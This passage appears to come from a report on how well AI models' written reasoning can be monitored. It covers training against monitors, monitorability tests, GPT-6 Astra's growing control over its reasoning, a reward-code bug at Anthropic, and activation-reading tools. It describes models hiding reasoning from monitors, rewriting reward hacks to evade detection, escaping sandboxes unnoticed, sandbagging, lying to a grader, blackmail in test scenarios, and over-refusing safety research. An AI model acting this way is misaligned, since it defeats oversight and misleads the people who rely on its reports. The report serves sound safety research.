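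Anwar and colleagues list as an open question whether the recovery would withstand later training or renewed pressure from a monitor. A direct test would repeat the original training on the recovered programming model and count the steps until the monitor's recall collapsed. If it collapsed faster than the first time, the recovery would have been little more than a temporary change in behaviour.

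### The dispute over supervising reasoning

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the strictest case for leaving reasoning alone in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method they use to find out how the model reached it, because training on that method teaches the model to defeat it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum post that collects arguments on both sides, quotes a similar warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. He warns that penalising detected bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

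The researcher Neel Nanda replies that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for a model's internals, which might show more directly whether the model acted for the right reasons. Korbak and colleagues also suggest that supervising written reasoning might lead models to reason more safely and could help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. They think a large improvement in behaviour could justify a small loss of monitorability, and that an unconditional ban on such supervision might rule out useful safety methods.

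Bronson Schoen, commenting on Nanda's argument, mainly stresses the need for a held-out detector, one that is not used in training. If developers train only on behaviour, they can still check the reasoning and the activations. If they train on activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they may have nothing left to check with. Schoen also expects companies to use any helpful technique until someone else proves that it hides misbehaviour, though the burden of proof should be on the companies.

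The effect of supervising a model's reasoning depends largely on what the supervision rewards. According to the forum post, Kaufmann and colleagues divide rewards for reasoning into those that agree with the reward for the answer, those that conflict with it and those that are unrelated to it. They predicted that only conflicting rewards would reduce monitorability, and their experiments confirmed that conflicting rewards do so. For example, a penalty for mentioning a cheat conflicts with a task reward that the cheat would earn. A reward for clear reasoning need not conflict with the task reward, so the case against punishing a model for mentioning a cheat doesn't apply to every kind of supervision.

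Using several monitors may also help. The post cites an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws in code under two monitors, one that read only the code and one that also read the model's reasoning. The model could not use its reasoning to hide flaws better without alerting the second monitor. This is encouraging, but a more capable model, or one trained for much longer, might still learn to do so.

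Matt MacDermott's argument in the same post favours using a detector to reject finished models instead of training against it. Suppose that 90% of a developer's training plans produce badly behaved models, and that a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. If the test is easy to satisfy without behaving well, training directly against it leaves the chance of a good model at about 10%. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and tries another plan, half of the models that pass will be good:

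(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

Only 18% of models would pass, and half of those would still be bad. The developer would need to train between five and six models on average to get one that passed, which would be very expensive for the largest models.

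## Measurements of written reasoning in current models

In the training experiments, researchers deliberately created the conditions that made reasoning less informative. OpenAI and AISI have also examined models in public use. They measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning, how hard a problem the model can solve without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what that reasoning shows when told to.

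How well a model can solve problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes, are only proxies for monitorability, because they measure ability rather than behaviour. But they help explain changes in monitorability. A model that needs to write less and controls its writing better could more easily leave out a line that reveals misbehaviour.

### Testing whether reasoning is informative

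To score a monitor, researchers need to know what the model really did. That is difficult when the question is, for example, whether a hint influenced an answer. In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, described three kinds of evaluation that get round the problem:

- *Intervention evaluations* change something in the prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor then has to find the influence of that change in the reasoning. In one example, the prompt warns the model that nobody will deploy it if it turns out to have advanced cybersecurity knowledge. One model's reasoning on a multiple-choice question included "So choose C to be wrong."
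- *Process evaluations* use problems that only a few methods can solve, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a small number of theorems. If the model gets the right answer, it must have used one of these methods, and the monitor looks for it in the text.
- *Outcome-property evaluations* use tasks where the result gives away what the model did. If a programming task is impossible but the model's program passes all the tests, the model must have subverted the tests somehow. The monitor looks for signs of that decision.

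In an intervention evaluation, a single answer can't show whether a hint mattered, because the model might have given that answer anyway. Suppose a model chooses option B in two of ten attempts without a hint, and in seven of ten when a hint points to B. The hint probably accounts for about five of those seven answers, but nobody can tell which five. The researchers therefore compare the monitor's verdicts on the two groups of attempts. They tell the monitor that the hint was present in both, so that it can distinguish the groups only by the model's own text. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later released most of the test material and added a filter that makes the results less sensitive to questions where random variation obscures the effect of the intervention.

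The score, g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the share of innocent cases left unflagged. A perfect monitor scores 1, one that flags a random half of all cases scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Guan and colleagues chose this score because models misbehave at different rates, which distorts more familiar measures such as F1. F1 combines the share of bad cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of bad cases and leaves 99% of innocent ones unflagged. Its F1 is 0.99 if half of all cases are bad, but drops to 0.66 if only 1% are bad, because half of its flags are then wrong. The monitor works equally well in both situations, and its g-mean² stays at 0.98.

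The score still depends on which model does the monitoring. Guan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor in most of their tests, while OpenAI used a newer model in its September 2026 tests. The two sets of scores are therefore not directly comparable.

Many of the evaluations involve no misbehaviour. As models become better behaved, researchers may see too few bad cases to measure how well a monitor catches them. Guan and colleagues hope that harmless tests can be used instead, and found some support for this in the correlations between tests on the models of the time.

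### Results from late 2025

Most of the leading models that Guan and colleagues tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. A monitor that read a model's reasoning without seeing its actions did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers. OpenAI's models tended to score higher than other companies' models in the tests that did not require tools. But the monitor was also an OpenAI model, and it may have been better at interpreting reasoning in a familiar style.

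Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and monitorability was often low when the reasoning was short. Developers can therefore improve monitorability by replacing a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can perform as well, but it uses more computing power in total. Guan and colleagues call this extra computation a monitorability tax.

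Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies also helped, though this result is preliminary. Letting a weak monitor think for longer improved its verdicts on a stronger model, and the improvement was steeper when the monitor could read the stronger model's reasoning.

Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even in the largest models they tested. When they deliberately rewarded models for hiding things in their reasoning, their evaluations detected the loss of monitorability, so the evaluations work in at least simple cases. They did not find the trends at the time particularly worrying, but thought monitorability might decline later, for example if developers penalised long reasoning or if larger models relied on it less.

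### Control over reasoning in early 2026

To hide a plan from a chain-of-thought monitor, a model would have to keep the plan out of its written reasoning while still working on it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported on models' ability to follow instructions about what their reasoning should look like, a simpler ability that hiding a plan would probably require.

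The test, CoT-Control, contains more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an established collection, in subjects such as science and programming, with one instruction about how to write the reasoning. The model might have to write only in lowercase letters, avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought in which the model follows the instruction.

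Scores for the leading models among the 13 tested ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they had not simply misunderstood the task. OpenAI's researchers found the low scores reassuring, because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning when asked may also be unable to keep a plan out of it. They called the test an early warning because they did not know why the models had so little control over their reasoning or whether that would change.

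Some trends were also encouraging. Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning than smaller ones, but the difference levelled off at the largest sizes, and models had less control when they reasoned for longer. In one 7-billion-parameter model, control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised them further, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

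### GPT-6 Astra

Control over reasoning had grown a great deal by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The safety report published with the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), compares Astra with two earlier models and includes results from AISI.

| Measurement | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that obeyed an instruction, OpenAI's test | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
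| Reasoning that obeyed an instruction, AISI's test | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of mathematics solved without written reasoning, AISI's test | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The figures from OpenAI's test cover only chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens. Without such a limit, a model could score higher just by writing less. A model with a 99% chance of obeying in each sentence would get through 20 sentences without a slip 82% of the time, but 200 sentences only 13% of the time. Astra's reasoning is usually shorter than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra's advantage in practice may be larger than the table shows.

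Astra was also less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaged over OpenAI's evaluations, a monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra at most reasoning lengths. Most of the overall difference arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty, which left out evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

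The gap did not close in two tests. The first used health questions in which the patient gave an opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. This resembles the thyroid diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied, where a fact influenced the written reasoning without appearing in it. The second test used impossible programming tasks. Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary programming practice, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often openly described it as getting round a restriction. OpenAI does not regard Astra's milder wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

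A monitor given only the model's actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor. Part of that improvement is real, since Astra's final answers in some tests were more open about what had influenced them. But in another test, where both models were instructed to leak confidential figures secretly, Astra scored as more monitorable because it hid the figures less skilfully. A monitor given both reasoning and actions, which is what OpenAI uses in practice, generally did worse on Astra.

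AISI also found that Astra wrote in a more compressed style than the earlier models. Its reasoning was generally understandable but contained more unclear phrases. Astra may not be an isolated case. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

### Solving problems without written reasoning

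To measure how much a model can do without text, AISI has it answer competition mathematics problems without writing any working. The model's *time horizon* is the difficulty at which it solves half of the problems, expressed as the time a strong student would need. A horizon of 30 minutes means that the model solves half of the problems that would take such a student 30 minutes, however long the model itself takes.

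*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported AISI's results from testing new models before their release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. According to the figures in 凤凰网, Astra solved problems that would take students who do well in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, while the most any earlier model had managed was about 6 minutes.

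AISI had warned in September that Astra's result might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a forum post, provides a partial check with 37 other sets of tasks, including science questions, puzzles and programming. For each task, the researchers had an estimate of how long a person would need. They fitted a curve of this form to the results:

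success rate = σ(−a × ln(t / h))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, a describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same squeezing function that probes use. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the success rate is 50%.

Astra got at least 98% right on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, and there were too few long tasks to find the limit of its ability. The researchers therefore added ten hypothetical sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The table shows how this changed the estimates for tasks with short answers.

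| Success rate | Real tasks only | Imaginary tasks added |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 hours | 18.7 minutes |
| 80% | 1 minute | 1.5 minutes |

The researchers think Astra's 50% horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Their earlier figure for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve half of any new tasks lasting two to four hours, in which case the one-hour upper limit comes from an assumption, not the data. The commenter would say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes.

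The row for 80% success barely depends on the imaginary tasks, and its estimate is more modest. Without written reasoning, Astra reaches that success rate only on tasks that take a person a minute or two. Reliability matters for misbehaviour that requires several correct decisions in a row. If a plan has five steps and the model gets each one right half the time, the whole plan succeeds about 3% of the time. At 80% per step, it succeeds about 33% of the time.

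Astra's ability to work without text also varies widely by task. It scored 77% on competition mathematics, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and 100% on questions about cause and effect, compared with 44%. The gains were smaller on sudoku (from 25% to 31%) and crosswords (from 14% to 24%). AISI's test uses mathematics, one of the areas where Astra improved most, so the increase from 6 to 40 minutes probably overstates the improvement in its general ability to plan without writing.

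### What in training causes the change

OpenAI's November 2026 study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined four parts of a model's development. Each affected one of the two proxies.

| Part of development | Proxy affected | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining that lowers perplexity | Reasoning without text | Improves it |
| Some changes of architecture | Reasoning without text | Improve it |
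| Reinforcement learning | Control over reasoning | Can increase it |
| Training on text from other models | Control over reasoning | Can increase it |

OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but takes them together as evidence that models become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds text, and pretraining aims to lower it. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can later do more without written reasoning. The correlation is strong, but it doesn't establish that perplexity is the cause, because models with low perplexity also tend to be larger and to have had more training.

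Developers lower perplexity because doing so makes models more capable, and a more capable model needs less written reasoning. This can happen without anyone penalising the reasoning or even looking at it. Deepfakes similarly began to blink as a by-product of better training data.

A deepfake that blinks no longer shows the sign that gave it away, but a model that can manage without written reasoning may still produce it. Better pretraining lets a model do more tasks without writing out its reasoning, though whether it stops doing so depends on its habits and the rest of its training. Astra's short and sometimes empty chains of thought suggest that the habit is weakening too. On long enough tasks, a Transformer still has to pass information through text.

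In March, more reinforcement learning was associated with models having less control over their written reasoning, but in November OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can increase that control. Both findings may be true, because the March result came from a single small model trained on mathematics. But a developer who had relied on the March trend would have expected Astra to have less control than its predecessors, when it had more.

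OpenAI attributes the fall in Astra's monitorability to greater capability, not to direct pressure on the reasoning or changes in architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September, disputes that capability is the whole explanation. It argues that the fall was much larger than earlier trends implied and that apparently nobody predicted it. It says Astra's general ability would have suggested a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes in AISI's mathematics test, rather than about 30.

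The commentary suggests two other possible causes. Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, meaning the network runs activations through some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. This allows more steps of calculation between pieces of readable text. Astra's pretraining data may also have contained many descriptions of companies reading their models' reasoning, from which Astra could have learned that its own reasoning is not private.

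OpenAI believes that recurrent depth has had little effect so far. Its November study shows that some architecture changes matter, but not how much recurrent depth contributed to Astra. The time-horizon argument is weaker if Astra had already seen some of the problems. Training a version of Astra without recurrent depth would help answer the question, but only OpenAI could do that. The answer matters in practice because a company can drop a design feature but is unlikely to agree to make its models less capable.

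### From ability to behaviour

A model that can control how it writes its reasoning, for example by using only lowercase on request, may never have a reason to hide a plan. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but ifeng (凤凰网) notes that this applies to tests with explicit instructions. The report gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. Even when instructed, models had difficulty leaving the content out once their reasoning reached tens of thousands of words.

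OpenAI got mixed results when it tested how Astra reacts to a monitor without being asked to hide anything. In one test, the researchers instructed Astra to attack a planted target and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote considerably less, and a monitor limited to the reasoning caught fewer of the attacks. In another test, they instructed Astra to answer questions wrongly on purpose, and mentioning the monitor made little difference to how much it caught. OpenAI told the model to misbehave in both tests, so the results don't show whether it would misbehave on its own.

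A model's abilities can also distort measurements of its monitorability. On impossible programming tasks, the monitor caught fewer of Astra's cheats when OpenAI asked the model to be less monitorable than when OpenAI asked it to be more monitorable. The same requests made little difference with GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with as much control as Astra could in principle behave differently in a monitorability test than elsewhere, which would make its scores unreliable when they are most needed.

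The strongest evidence that monitoring still works comes from tasks that Astra can't do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI gave it programming work and a secret mathematics problem that it needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved the problems, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected the mathematics every time. That monitor had instructions to look for unrelated mathematics, which is easier than looking for misbehaviour of an unknown kind. The result still fits the argument from necessity, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal the reasoning such problems need inside innocent-looking text.

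Monitoring actions does not fully make up for weaker evidence in the reasoning, since AISI also found that recent models more often escaped simulated sandboxes without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. Recovery training of the kind Anwar and colleagues tested might slow these trends, though nobody has yet reported using it on a model like Astra. OpenAI is looking for ways to reverse the growth in control in future models and is investigating monitors that read activations.

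## What developers report from their own training runs

Each developer decides whether to use a monitor's verdicts in training, and outsiders can rarely check. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives an unusually detailed account. It covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic tried to keep its monitors out of the model's training, but because of a bug it only partly succeeded.

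### Held-out monitors in practice

Anthropic monitors the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, audits it before release and monitors its use afterwards. It does not train directly against any of these checks. Its procedure for repairing a fault copies a standard precaution in machine learning, where developers fit a model to one set of examples, tune it on another and test it on a third that they have kept aside:

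1. The monitors and audits serve as the test set. Nobody trains against them, or keeps adjusting a repair until they stop raising the alarm.
2. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a small, fixed evaluation that recreates it, and they try out repairs on that.
3. The training data for the repair come from a third set of situations, different from both.

If an audit catches a model blackmailing an engineer in a fictional office scenario, training the model on that scenario might teach it only that blackmail is wrong in that office. The model would then pass the audit but still blackmail people elsewhere. Anthropic found blackmail in tests of this kind. The fix took several months to develop, and the new training data looked very different from the test.

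### Acting on what a monitor finds

This procedure doesn't remove all selection. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitors' findings influence training indirectly, and that repeatedly adjusting a model in response to an evaluation can have much the same effect as training on that evaluation. Its answer is to find and fix the cause of a problem, instead of trying changes until the problem stops showing up.

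Anthropic's models had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced this to an imbalance in the training data, which had taught the models to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. Staff showed that these features changed the refusal rate, then corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests. Anthropic has deliberately not tried to correct some other behaviour, such as whistleblowing, because it has not investigated the causes thoroughly enough.

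When Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, the model sometimes gave itself access it was not supposed to have, or destroyed things to get round an obstacle. Anthropic added training tasks that penalise this behaviour. They reward the model for avoiding it, not for finishing the job, so the model gains nothing by misbehaving less visibly. Some of the tasks start after the misbehaviour has happened and train the model to admit it.

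These are sensible precautions, but staff still learn from the monitors which problems to work on, and probably also whether a repair has worked in real use. Selection between versions can therefore still occur, however carefully the company makes each repair. The pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, because a pass or fail for a whole version of a model conveys at most one bit of information, while reinforcement learning scores each of a vast number of attempts. It is hard to measure how much this weaker pressure adds up to over several generations of models.

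Anthropic also tested its training monitor by running a key component on a set of realistic reward hacks, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly. The component flagged about 90% of them often enough that the company would have treated them as a severe problem. Mythos Preview then tried to make hacks that the monitor reliably caught harder to detect by rewriting their transcripts. With one attempt per transcript, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe problem. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

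Anthropic calls the 50-attempt test unrealistically adversarial, because training never gives the model feedback from this monitor. That is fair as long as it remains true, but if the monitor's feedback did enter training, reinforcement learning would give the model far more than 50 attempts.

Developers can also fail to interpret what a held-out monitor finds. During training, Anthropic noticed reward hacking that loosely resembled Mythos Preview's later behaviour in real use. It was unsure whether the hacking would carry over, and has said that it was not aware of the level of risk when it first let staff use the model.

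### How reward code came to see the reasoning

Anthropic's policy was not to train against any monitor that reads a model's reasoning or activations. But because of a technical error, the code that calculated rewards could read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

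An earlier, separate error had exposed the reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been visible to graders, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to prevent this.

Critics argued that the larger error made the reasoning of all three models less trustworthy as evidence of their intentions. They worried even more about what it implied about Anthropic's procedures, since a similar error with a more dangerous model could lead its developer to trust a misleading safety test. They also credited Anthropic for disclosing the error and accepted that its assessment of Mythos Preview did not rely much on the reasoning text.

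Anthropic says that reading a model's reasoning is not generally a reliable way to tell whether the model is attempting something harmful. Its narrower claim is that if a subject doesn't appear legibly in the reasoning text, the model is probably not reasoning about it through a long series of steps. This is the argument from necessity again, and it would still hold after some training against the text, because such training mostly changes what a model tends to write down rather than what it needs to write down.

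One commenter doubted that the error had any effect, arguing that the reward in an office task depends on whether the model did the work, not on what it was thinking. Others replied that the reasoning probably did matter, because developers often grade such tasks with another language model. That grader's instructions might well include general standards of conduct, which a stated plan to cheat would violate. Even a grader asked only whether the work was done might give a lower score to a model that said it was cutting corners.

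The commenter's argument holds for a simple program that compares a result with the right answer, because the program ignores any text it isn't written to use. The argument is weaker for a language model that reads the whole transcript. Anthropic confirms that in some cases preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them, were given the reasoning, so at least part of the reward could have depended on it.

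The critics proposed a check that could settle this:

1. Take a random sample of training episodes.
2. Change the chain of thought in each one, and leave the actions and the answer exactly as they were.
3. Calculate the reward again and see whether it has moved.

A language model grader may score the same episode slightly differently each time, so the tester also has to grade the unchanged episodes more than once. Suppose an episode usually scores between 0.68 and 0.72. If the score drops to 0.50 when the tester adds a line to the reasoning that announces a shortcut, the reward depends on the reasoning, and training has been penalising candour. If the score stays at about 0.70 whatever the reasoning contains, exposing the reasoning to the grader was harmless, at least for that kind of task.

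It is easier to find out that the code can see the reasoning at all. The critics suggested reading exactly what the graders received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, a sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, like the earlier one in Opus 4.6, the chance is about 1%, so the automated check would be the better tool. The critics guessed that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of work, and that setting up a process that reliably prevents such errors would have taken a couple of weeks.

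Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks some effect is plausible. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, it did just as well, so the original wording was not storing information that a human reader would miss. But in SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without alerting a monitor, the success rate in transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. In a similar in-house test, Mythos Preview scored slightly above or slightly below its predecessor, depending on the setting.

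It is unclear whether the training error caused the rise on SHADE-Arena, because Mythos Preview is also much more capable than earlier models, which could explain the rise equally well. Its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, is a poor comparison because it was trained with the same error.

### Habits passed on through transcripts

One of the critics agreed that Claude models put less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's models do, largely because of training, but did not think the accidental exposures were the main reason. Claude sometimes does its thinking in the answer and does not separate the two sharply, so training on answers probably shapes its reasoning too. The critic also suspected that the example transcripts from which new models learn to reason contribute.

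Anthropic traces this second influence to Mythos Preview's early training, when the model learned to imitate transcripts from earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic calls this the main indirect incentive it knows of for reasoning to look a particular way. A new model can therefore learn to leave harmful content out of its reasoning even if nobody grades that reasoning.

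Filtering the transcripts can make this worse. Anthropic says it screened some of the transcripts with filters that had access to the chain of thought, which was the other exception to its policy besides the technical error. Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts, the model cheats in 20, and its reasoning openly states the plan in 10 of those. A filter that discards those 10 halves the number of cheats, but every cheat left in the next model's training data is one that the reasoning doesn't reveal. A filter that also caught the unstated cheats would avoid this problem, but those are the hardest to find.

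OpenAI found a link between training on other models' text and control over reasoning. This is related evidence, but it does not show that concealment passes from one generation of models to the next, as Anthropic's account would allow. If concealment does pass on this way, correcting the reward code would prevent new damage but leave the older habits in the data. A developer would also have to replace the transcripts or use something like the recovery training that Anwar and colleagues tested.

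### Practice at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally exposed their models' reasoning to the reward, so good intentions were evidently not enough to prevent it. This happened at OpenAI even though Anthropic's critics praised the company for apparently keeping reasoning out of the reward.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes how the company monitors its own AI agents as they work. The bottom layer consists of activation probes. Above them are a language model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, and people respond to what these find. Starting with probes makes sense because the model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds almost no computation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic.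 It sees a separate design problem in monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to hide things.

The company's safety report on GPT-6 Astra describes the model's underlying alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers want, as the main protection against harm. Monitoring mainly gives the company a better view of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise describes combining monitoring during training and deployment with fixed tests and with audits that search for faults, and acknowledges that each approach has gaps.

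Google DeepMind's interpretability team studies the inner workings of models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team reports that it has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards practical safety problems where experiments can show whether a method helps.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the decline of written reasoning as one of the reasons. If more of the reasoning happens inside the network, monitors have to examine the network itself. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model in the Mythos series, the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also points to OpenAI's findings on Astra.

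### How activations become text

Probes are little help to an investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool developed at Anthropic that writes a description of whatever a model's activations contain. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an article for general readers, contrasts this tool with the company's earlier ones, whose outputs were complicated.

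A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under investigation:

1. The researchers record the activations, *h*, at one token in a middle-to-late layer of the original model.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives this list of numbers in place of a word and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to work out the original numbers. Its attempt is *ĥ*.
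4. Training adjusts both copies to make the error, ‖h − ĥ‖², as small as possible. This is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.

The idea is that a description can lead back to the right numbers only if it captures what was in them. The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − (average error / average error from always guessing the mean activations)

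If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the share explained is 0.7. Before the main training, the researchers taught both copies to work with summaries of ordinary text. The share explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this step and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished versions.

This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to make sense. The two copies could develop a private code in which words mean one thing to the reconstructor and another to a human reader. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

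### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the tool when it examined Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and in one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

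The same pattern appeared in four other transcripts, each with a different language. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is very strong corroboration, because the descriptions led to evidence outside the model that anyone with access to the data could check.

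Another case looked more like dishonesty. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how much each internal feature contributes to an output, also showed that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's.

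Descriptions of a model's activations can also suggest that it suspects a test. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and it never mentioned in its reasoning that the scenario might be a test. But one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that description is accurate, the model's good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real situation. Santos-Grueiro described this problem, and activations are one of the few places to look for it.

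No one can check directly what a model believes, so the researchers tested whether their measure of awareness changed as expected. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware of a test if the description of any one token indicated awareness. The measure was higher in test transcripts than in real use. It fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, and it rose or fell when they altered the activations to make the model more or less suspicious. These results held even in transcripts where the model almost never mentioned a test.

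Real conversations still showed a low rate of apparent test awareness, some of which may come from the counting rule. If each description had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and these mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would have at least one such mistake among their 50 descriptions. The method is therefore better for comparing groups of transcripts than for judging a single one.

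Editing a description can show whether it captures something the model uses. In a toy experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt included information that even numbers would be rewarded. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably changed the reward the model expected, rather than just making certain words more likely.

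Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a more troubling result from the tool. In one training transcript, the instructions ruled out macros (small stored programs), but the model used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. Its visible output contained no reasoning about this, but the tool's descriptions suggested that it was thinking about how to mislead a grader. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have found no stated intention to mislead, although one that compared the claim with the program could still have caught the lie. The *System Card* also covers large-scale monitoring of activations in reinforcement learning transcripts.

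### Descriptions that are partly wrong

The descriptions often contain false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser might name a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about the subject were more often right than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be used to verify any single claim. More training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims.

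These checks work for claims about the text, which researchers can compare with the text itself, but not for claims about what the model intends. The researchers therefore use the tool mainly to suggest explanations, which they then test by other means. In a separate exercise, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model found the cause of its misbehaviour more effectively with the tool, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

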